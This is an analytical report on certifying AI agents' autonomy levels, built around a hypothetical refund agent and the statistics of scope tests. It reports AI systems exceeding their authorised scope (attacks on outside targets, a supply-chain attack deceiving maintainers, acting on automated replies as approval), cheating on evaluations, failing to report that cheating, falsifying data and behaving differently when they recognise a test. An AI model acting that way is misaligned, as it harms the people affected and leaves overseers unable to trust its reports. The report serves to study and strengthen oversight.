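A change to the agent's technical specification or setting can invalidate the certificate, because either can alter how the agent deals with its user. For example, Feng and colleagues say that adding a tool that can modify a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could have a similar effect. The developer would then repeat the whole procedure with an updated agent and case, although the issuer could move faster if the changes were minor.

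This rule would apply to the shop's new model in April, its new instruction in May and its new address tool in June. But it wouldn't apply if customers discovered a phrase that stopped the agent from seeking approval, since neither the specification nor the setting would have changed. The proposal also gives no expiry date, so an unchanged agent could keep its certificate indefinitely.

*Soei* (2026), a proposal for agents that write software, would deal with both problems by tying autonomy to continuing evidence. An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of task and lose it automatically if a measure from repeated tests or records of its real work crossed a set threshold, for example after a model upgrade. The refund agent could then lose permission to settle disputed claims but keep it for routine ones.

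### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can't establish an agent's autonomy level, because they measure only how well the agent completes tasks. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help. It measures the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, T.

In the first round, the agent works alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is a level 5 agent. If it doesn't, the tester runs the tasks again with the kind of help a level 4 user gives, such as approving or rejecting actions. The next round adds the advice and feedback a level 3 user gives, and the rounds continue until the agent reaches T. The tester then uses records of the help the agent received to assign a level.

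Suppose an issuer tests the refund agent on 100 routine and 100 disputed claims in each round, and sets T at 95%. These results are invented:

| Round | Help from staff | Routine claims settled correctly | Disputed claims settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level 5) | None | 97% | 71% |
| 2 (level 4) | Approve or reject proposals | 98% | 88% |
| 3 (level 3) | Also give advice | 98% | 96% |

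The agent handles routine claims alone but reaches 95% on disputed ones only in the third round, so the issuer classes it as level 3. Testing down to level 1 would take five rounds. To save money, the issuer could start at the level it expects, then give more help if the agent fails and less if it succeeds.

The result depends heavily on T. At 85% the same agent would be level 4, and at 70% it would be level 5. Feng and colleagues don't say what T should be or who should set it, so two issuers could run identical tests and award different levels.

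### Needing help and asking for it

The certificate is supposed to establish that an agent won't act with more autonomy than its level allows. A more serious problem with using this evaluation to award certificates is that it finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, and an agent can need help without ever asking for it.

In the invented results, the agent got 29 disputed claims wrong when it worked alone. It might have stopped each time to wait for a clerk when none was available, or it might have confidently refunded the wrong people. The score would be 71% either way, but only stopping shows the restraint the shop wants.

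If the agent is the overconfident one and staff volunteer their advice in the third round, it passes and is classed as level 3, alongside agents that consult people. If staff wait for it to ask, it may never reach T, and the procedure would push it down towards level 1, the lowest autonomy level, even though it is the agent most inclined to act alone.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes real agents like this, which sent emails, managed files and ran commands by themselves but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner.

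The evaluation can also overstate an agent's autonomy. If the supplier installs a better model and the unassisted score on disputed claims rises to 96%, the agent is rated level 5, even if it still consults a clerk whenever one is available. Overstating autonomy is less dangerous than understating it, but this result undermines Feng and colleagues' position that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because the level changed with capability alone.

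Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests, and their records of help would contain some of that information. However, their procedure assigns the level according to when the agent reaches T. A developer can reasonably use this to guess which level to aim for, but an issuer needs another way to check that an agent stays within its level.

### Testing the cap itself

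The most direct test would use tasks that the agent could complete well on its own but is not allowed to. An issuer could send the refund agent 200 valid claims of between $201 and $400, with a clerk available who helps only when asked. Suppose the agent seeks approval for 188 and pays the other 12 without asking. Every customer gets the right refund, so a test that measured only success would score the agent at 100% and miss the 12 breaches that a test of the cap would find.

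Zhang and Xu argue for this kind of standard. They write that certification should examine whether an agent completes a task, stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that someone can review. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for the ethical evaluation of agents, would assess whether an agent stays within scope, seeks confirmation, allows people to intervene and escalates appropriately.

The issuer would also need to make oversight inconvenient, because an agent that seeks approval only when approval comes quickly hasn't shown much restraint. The clerk might take an hour to answer while the customer complains, or reject a refund that the customer then requests again in different words. The issuer should also count unnecessary requests. An agent that asked about every $15 refund would never exceed its cap, but its clerks would soon approve requests without reading them, a risk that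 Feng and colleagues raise for level 4.

The amount of evidence should depend on what the issuer is trying to establish. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy, which makes sense for safety because fewer people are there to catch mistakes. But showing that an agent stays within its certified level of autonomy takes more evidence at lower levels. A level 1 certificate requires evidence that the agent practically never acts without permission, while a level 5 certificate sets no cap because there is no higher level.

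Feng and colleagues treat code inspection as a low-effort preliminary check because it doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. But it can show that the refund tool rejects unapproved payments, which is better evidence for that part of the cap than a few hundred trials in which the agent happened to ask for approval. Some later certificates rely on software that enforces limits in this way.

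Even a well-tested agent can exceed its level if its user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many of them were probably still watching it work.

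Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends jointly on the model, the user and the product, so tests before deployment can't fully characterise it. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the work was overwhelmingly software engineering, where people can check results more easily than in most other jobs. Even so, if a manager at the shop can turn off approvals with one click, an agent certified at level 4 can be running at level 5 the same day. The issuer could require the developer to lock that setting, or test the agent with the most permissive settings and certify it at the resulting level. Logs from the shop would then help show whether the certified settings were still in use.

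### Who would issue the certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits or companies could issue the certificates. They name the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They mention Cloudflare as the closest existing analogy. This internet company offers encryption and authentication certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements.

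The analogy makes the job look easier than it is. Software can check a configuration requirement in seconds, but checking an agent's restraint requires a set of tasks, people or agents to play the user, and a decision about how many breaches to tolerate. Feng and colleagues leave all of these to the issuer. They also don't settle who would pay the issuer, which could affect its independence, or what would happen to an agent that exceeded its level after certification.

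An issuer would also have little evidence to work from. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found documented third-party testing for only three.

### How others have used the levels

Later authors have adopted the five levels more readily than the certificates. Staufer and colleagues used the levels to grade the agents in their index. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. They placed general chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5.

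Most products covered a range of levels, such as 2 to 4 for ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's business customers decide whether its agents' actions require approval, and agents that start automatically can run without it. A certificate giving only the highest level would be accurate for such products, but a buyer would learn little from it about everyday use. The shop would learn more from a separate level for each task, such as level 5 for finding orders and level 4 for issuing refunds.

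*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels to help organisations sort the agents they build for themselves by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. Other scales are in use, however, and their terms can conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a scale whose level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A certificate would have to name its scale, or a buyer could misread whether "consultant" refers to the user or the agent.

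The most substantial reply comes from ExxonMobil staff. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) say Feng and colleagues describe the human roles clearly, but point out that the framework has no explicit method for assessing an agent's capability or weighing the consequences of giving it a particular level of autonomy. Zheng, Dong and colleagues use two scales. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then decide how much autonomy to allow, based on the possible harm, whether staff can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable.

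They describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs with less autonomy than they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job once staff set a goal, but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is only allowed to advise them, partly because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

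This separation helps explain the problem with assisted evaluation, which estimates something close to Zheng and colleagues' capability level, while the certificate is about the autonomy an agent is allowed. Zheng and colleagues also assess a group of agents as one system. In the drilling-data system, each agent handles a limited task, but together they can diagnose a fault and start the repair, so the whole system gets a higher capability level than any of its parts. An issuer that did the same would notice, before certifying a level 1 agent, if its operator was another agent.

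## Tests of whether agents stay within scope, and what they can prove

Certifiers must judge how much a set of trials reveals about an agent's later behaviour. In the simplest case, where an auditor runs many trials and sees no breach of the agent's limits, the auditor can calculate this precisely, but the calculation depends on assumptions that real tests often violate. Tests of leading models in 2026 also show that the measured breach rate can vary enormously with how the tester sets up and scores the trials.

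### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent breaches its limits in a fraction p of cases, and the trials are independent of each other. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n trials cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. An auditor who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the largest p that the record leaves open is the solution to

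(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches a day at that rate, with 10,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
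| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The auditor's 500 clean trials from March therefore can't rule out up to 60 breaches a day. That figure is an upper limit, and the agent may never breach its limits at all. Whether the shop should worry also depends on the type of breach. It could probably tolerate ten refunds of $210 a day, but not ten strangers getting into customers' accounts.

If an agent breaches its scope once in n trials, the upper bound on its breach rate is about 4.7/n, compared with about 3/n if it never does. An auditor who sees one breach therefore needs roughly 4,700 trials, instead of 3,000, to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%.

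Allowing retries also weakens the evidence. An agent with a true breach rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a breach. If its developer can submit it unchanged up to twenty times, the chance of passing at least once rises to 64%. A scheme without a limit on resubmissions, such as Feng and colleagues', would need to record every attempt on the certificate, including failures.

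### When the bound fails

The formula counts trials, but an auditor can produce 3,000 trials by writing 30 scenarios and running each one 100 times with different names and order numbers. If the agent handles every version of a scenario in the same way, the auditor has really made only 30 observations, and the bound is about 10%. Statisticians deal with the cases in between by calculating an effective number of trials:

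effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per scenario, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 trials per scenario and ρ at 0.2, the 3,000 trials provide as much information as about 144 independent trials, which gives a bound of 2%. The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every trial had the same outcome. A supplier that advertises thousands of passed tests should therefore also say how many different situations the tests covered.

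The bound describes an average over the cases in the test, so it can understate the risk from an adaptive attacker who keeps trying until a message works. If each new attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, a fraudster who makes 700 attempts has about an even chance of success. The fraudster can then reuse and share the successful message, and the breach rate among customers who send it could approach 100%.

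Some developers already report results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, covers tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In one set of internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, counting each query separately. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used a different set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The two sets aren't directly comparable. But a supplier would prefer to print a per-query figure on a certificate, while a shop that expects persistent fraudsters needs the figure for repeated attempts. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts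 the attacker had.

The bound also applies only to the population of cases from which the auditor drew the trials. A bound from clean trials in English doesn't apply when customers write in Spanish, and one from trials in March doesn't apply to the returns that follow Christmas. An auditor can argue that the new cases resemble the old ones, but more trials of the old kind don't strengthen that argument.

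### One model, several breach rates

OpenAI and a government institute both examined whether GPT-6 Astra stays within scope, and their tests show how much a test's design can matter. In one of its tests, OpenAI gave the model exceptionally hard hacking exercises and planted decoy systems outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test without its usual cyber safeguards.

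OpenAI also reports the 0% in its launch announcement, apparently for the same test, but gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may come from the reasoning setting. If so, a certificate would have to specify that setting.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and got a very different result. The simulated hacking exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models generated every tool's responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

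That thirtyfold improvement came from clearer instructions, which is a strong argument for making an agent's owner finish writing the boundary before anyone tests the agent. It doesn't make the agent safe, because two breaches in 500 independent runs still leave an upper bound of about 1.3% on the breach rate.

On 28 September AISI published a fuller account of its work on Astra. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet even when AISI's revised instructions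 limited the exercise to a list of local systems.

Astra looks much safer than the other model in OpenAI's decoy test, but much more dangerous in AISI's test. Both results can be right, because a model can leave a planted decoy alone and still attack outside software when that looks like the only way to finish a task. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero attacks in the decoy test don't establish that it would respect every boundary in real settings.

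Another set of tests in the system card is closer to the refund agent's work. OpenAI gave its models office tasks in email, web browsing, sales software and similar applications. The instructions were ambiguous, which made mistakes likely, but there was always a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval.

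| Test | Who ran it | What counted as a breach | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises with decoys | OpenAI | A substantial attack on a decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated hacking, internet not mentioned | AISI | Malicious action outside the scope | Not given | 12.0% |
| Simulated hacking, internet ruled out | AISI | Malicious action outside the scope | Not given | 0.4% |
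| Simulated hacking, September account | AISI | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Office tasks, no confirmation policy | OpenAI | An unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Office tasks, with confirmation policy | OpenAI | An unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% |

A shop that read only the first row would think Astra had solved the problem. After reading the last row, it probably wouldn't give the model a refund tool without other protection. OpenAI designed the office tasks to cause errors, so 4.3% isn't a forecast for ordinary customers. But it is far above 0.1%, which would already mean ten breaches a day.

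AISI also found that an agent can ask for permission and then act without a person's approval, which matters for any boundary with an escalation rule. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In 27% of cases, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated. A refund agent could fail in the same way by passing a $300 claim to a clerk and treating the clerk's out-of-office message as approval. An auditor who checked only whether the agent asked would miss this failure, so the test needs cases where the answer is unclear or missing.

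A certificate based on any of these tests would have to state which safeguards were running. The shop's customers will normally deal with an agent whose filters are on, so a test with the filters off may overstate the danger to them. But the filters can fail, and a test with them on shows little about what the agent would do without them. It would be reasonable to ask for both results, labelled separately.

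### Ten runs out of 122

In an earlier AISI test, agents could reach real systems. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents attempting a hacking exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

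Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. But AISI tested seven models, and they behaved differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | Up to about 7% |

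The combined figure of 8.2% therefore describes none of the models well. The other five had no breaches, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a breach rate as high as 28%.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. A breach in one run therefore made a breach in the next more likely, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. An auditor who tests copies of the refund agent in a shared test shop could have the same problem if one copy's notes on a customer's record affect how the next copy treats that customer. Resetting the shop after every trial would prevent this.

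AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and AISI explains that it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The agents therefore arguably broke no stated rule. A certification body could not use that defence for an agent it had passed, because customers would reasonably expect a certified agent not to attack strangers. Its scheme would need some general prohibitions that apply even when the owner hasn't written them down.

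AISI discovered the breaches when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system and staff reviewed the runs. It had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran. An auditor who records only whether each task succeeded could report a clean test even if the agent did serious damage along the way.

### When success breaks the rules

METR, which Feng and colleagues suggested could issue autonomy certificates, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

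GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and detected it more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR then calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
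| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The longest estimate is more than twenty times the shortest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

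A time horizon measures capability, so none of the three figures measures whether a model stays within scope. But a test of the refund agent would involve the same choice about how to count breaches. Suppose the agent settles 900 of 1,000 claims correctly within its limits, settles 60 correctly by exceeding them, and gets the other 40 wrong. Its success rate is 90% if the auditor counts the breaches as failures, 96% if they count as successes, and 95.7% if they are discarded. All three scores are respectable, and a shop that saw only one wouldn't learn that the agent exceeded its limits 60 times. A certificate should list the number of breaches separately from any score for completing the work.

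In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attempted it. According to The Decoder, the rates in its cybersecurity tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Chance could easily explain the gap between those two if AISI ran each about as often as GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably report their cheating when AISI asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. The log of an agent's tool calls is therefore much better evidence than the agent's own account.

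### A new version needs a new test

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, which deceived people to attack targets outside its scope.

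Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and reported no attacks in its decoy test. A certificate naming only "Astra" would have suggested to buyers that the model's successor behaved at least as well, whereas one tied to the exact version, as Feng and colleagues propose, would have lapsed.

The decision also shows that scope tests can be more useful for failing an agent than for passing one. A few clear breaches prove that an agent can break its limits, whereas thousands of clean trials only put an upper bound on how often it does so. OpenAI acted on that kind of evidence even though doing so went against its commercial interest. A certification body could likewise refuse a certificate after far fewer trials than it would need to award one.

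OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In December AISI reported on a capability test in which the model had to break into a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

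Attacking the network was the assigned task, so this test provides no evidence on whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within scope, though it indicates how much damage such a model might do outside it. Even as a measure of capability, the result depends on the setup. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, against a network with no security staff, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and that users must pass a separate check to get its cyber functions, UNIAN reports. A buyer who sees "GPT-6.2 Astra" on a test report would need to know which configuration was tested.

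### Evaluation awareness

A weakness of all these tests is that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and counting how often it mentions a test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the same high setting. Training can raise the rate, as Apollo and OpenAI had earlier found when it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

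Apollo's other results for Astra looked excellent. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With 10,000 runs, the statistical uncertainty about Astra's rate is small. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because its evaluation awareness was high and testing lasted only three days. More runs would have made the 0.17% more precise, but they wouldn't have shown how Astra behaves outside a test.

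A simple model shows the effect on the 3/n bound. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a fraction a of trials, and it never mistakes real work for a test. Only the remaining trials then provide evidence about its real work, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the model recognises 50% of the trials as tests, only 1,500 of 3,000 clean trials count, and they support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. An auditor could fix that by running twice as many trials. If the model recognises 99%, only 30 trials count and the bound is 10%. Nobody knows the true share, because the measured rates include only awareness that the model put into words. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

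Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded they weren't real, the 29.2% would overstate the danger. AISI is not much reassured by this, because in earlier incidents other models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. A refund agent that paid out $5,000 because it mistook a real customer for a test would cost the shop as much as a reckless one.

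METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A certification body that has only a test showing no misbehaviour has no obvious way to tell whether the agent behaves well or hides its misbehaviour.

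### Making the test look like work, and checking the work itself

Testers can reduce evaluation awareness by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The study still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. A model that can't reliably identify a test may still suspect one, and later models may be better at identifying them.

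OpenAI collected 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new ending, with a software simulator supplying the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's endings (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

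Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks. That is far below the rates in Apollo's tests, but well above the 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is better evidence than invented puzzles would give, but OpenAI was grading its own model on its own employees' tasks, and it cautions that outside users' work may differ. The shop could commission a similar test that replays last year's refund conversations up to the customer's final message.

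Production logs involve no simulation, since the customers and the money are real. At 10,000 claims a day, three days of logs contain 30,000 cases, and a program can compare every payment with the $200 limit. If it finds no breach, the upper bound on the breach rate for that rule is 0.01%, subject to the same warnings about similar cases. But a person has to judge whether the agent should have escalated an ambiguous complaint, and a reviewer who reads 100 conversations a day would need a month to read 3,000.

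Logs have two other weaknesses as evidence for a certificate. They don't exist until the agent is at work, so the first customers take the risk, unless the shop starts with small refunds or has a clerk approve each one. They also record only what customers have tried, so a year without a breach may mean either that the agent resists fraud or that no competent fraudster has tried to defraud the shop yet.

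Unannounced checks can fill part of that gap. The auditor poses as a customer in the live chat and submits claims that test whether the agent stays within scope, much as mystery shoppers test retail staff. The agent handles these claims through the same channel and with the same tools as any others, so they are harder to tell from real work if the auditor's accounts and orders look ordinary. The shop would have to know enough to recover the money, but the staff who maintain the agent shouldn't know which claims are the auditor's.

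Ten such claims a day would add up to 3,000 in 300 days, enough for a bound of 0.1% if the agent handled them all correctly. But the shop changed its agent in April, May and June, and each change may restart the count. At this rate, a shop that changes its agent every month can collect at most about 300 correct results for each version, which leaves the bound at 1%.

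## AIUC-1: a commercial certificate for agents

Companies can already get a certificate for an AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for agents in large companies (Fortune, 2025). Its certificate, AIUC-1, applies to a particular agent, not to the company that runs it.

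AIUC expects its tests to give insurers enough information to underwrite agents, which means deciding whether to insure them and at what price. One of its three founders, Rune Kvist, was among Anthropic's first employees, and another, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the standard's requirements and controls as of 15 July. It lists 53 requirements in six areas, but AIUC has merged two into others, leaving 51.

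| Area | Requirements | What one of them means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It can't show one customer's orders to another |
| Security | 10 | It can't reach systems outside its authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | It doesn't give healthcare advice in the shop's chat |
| Reliability | 4 | Its refund tool blocks unauthorised payments |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves any change of model |
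| Society | 2 | It has guardrails against helping with cyberattacks |

Each requirement breaks down into controls, the specific things a company does to meet it. There are 130 controls, 65 of them mandatory, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which Jack Limebear wrote for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. Some whole requirements are optional, including one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

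Only six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outsiders. These tests must each take place at least every three months, and they cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's scope, risks the client has defined, hallucinations (false statements that the agent presents as fact) and the agent's use of its tools. Most of the other requirements deal with safeguards, policies and records. AIUC-1 therefore combines product certification with management-system certification, which is roughly what the refund agent needs.

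Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, approves of this design because the requirements map onto existing standards and cover aspects of agents that those standards omit. A company that already has a security certificate can reuse some of the evidence it gathered for that certificate.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an American firm that audits against it. This is faster than ISC2's three-year cycle for CISSP and should help the standard keep up with new kinds of fraud. But two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which release each certificate refers to.

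### The controls on unauthorised actions

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example, so the standard is easy to apply to the refund agent. The most relevant requirements are B006 (preventing unauthorised actions), D003 (restricting unsafe tool calls) and D004 (outside testing of tool calls). The right-hand column shows one way the shop might meet each one.

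| Control | What it involves | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| B006.1 | Restrict the agent to authorised services | The agent has no connection to the customer-accounts system |
| B006.2 | Monitor for actions beyond the security boundary | Staff get an alert if the agent tries to connect to it |
| D003.1 | Check and authorise each tool call | The refund tool rejects a payment of $240 |
| D003.2 | Limit the rate or value of transactions | The tool pays no more than $200 on any order |
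| D003.3 | Log tool calls | The shop can see every refund the agent attempted |
| D003.4 (optional) | Require human approval for sensitive actions | A clerk approves claims above $200 |
| D004.1 | Have outsiders test tool calls every three months | Testers pose as customers and try to get more than $200 |

These controls fit much of the shop's boundary well. If the agent can't connect to the accounts system, it can't change account details there, however persuasive a customer is. The spending limit in D003.2 could also stop the agent from paying a $300 claim as two refunds of $150.

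However, the shop decides what the limit applies to. It could set a limit of $200 per payment instead of $200 per order and apparently still meet D003. Meeting the standard can show that the shop has a limit and that the software enforces it, but someone still has to check that it is the right limit. The address tool that the shop adds in June raises the same problem. Once the shop authorises the tool, using it is within the agent's scope, even though nobody has decided whether a delivery address is an account detail.

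Making D003.4 optional leaves a larger gap, because the shop's boundary requires the agent to pass claims above $200 to a human. The shop could meet the mandatory controls with a tool that rejects every claim above $200, so a customer with a valid $260 claim might never reach a clerk. A buyer who cares about escalation should ask whether the audit included D003.4.

The standard also makes it optional to record approvals as part of a full log of the agent's work. Without that record, an auditor would struggle to find the failure AISI saw in GPT-6 Astra, which asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

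D004 produces the most direct evidence of how an agent behaves. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an entry in myctrl.tools' online catalogue of controls, marks it as mandatory. The company must keep records of the testers' qualifications, the scope of the tests, the results and any fixes. But D004 sets no minimum number of trials or maximum number of breaches, so two agents could meet it with very different evidence.

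The shop can make the tests more relevant through two other requirements. C001 requires it to list the risks of its own agent, and C012 requires outsiders to test the high-risk ones every three months. If the shop lists split refunds, the testers should try to obtain them. This is a sensible way to certify agents whose owners set different limits, but it depends on the owner thinking of the risk.

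The evidence for the two requirements on society is much weaker. To show that an agent is protected against misuse in cyberattacks, a company should supply the model developer's own test results. For an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, those would presumably be OpenAI's, which looked far better than AISI's.

### From scoping to the certificate

Suppose the shop applies for AIUC-1. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the audit firm Schellman, says the process starts with scoping, in which the shop chooses which agent to submit. Companies with several agents typically begin with those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst potential consequences.

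AIUC's staff then compare the shop's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard. They might find that the refund tool checks each payment but has no limit per order. AIUC works with the shop to fix such gaps, for example by updating policies or changing the software.

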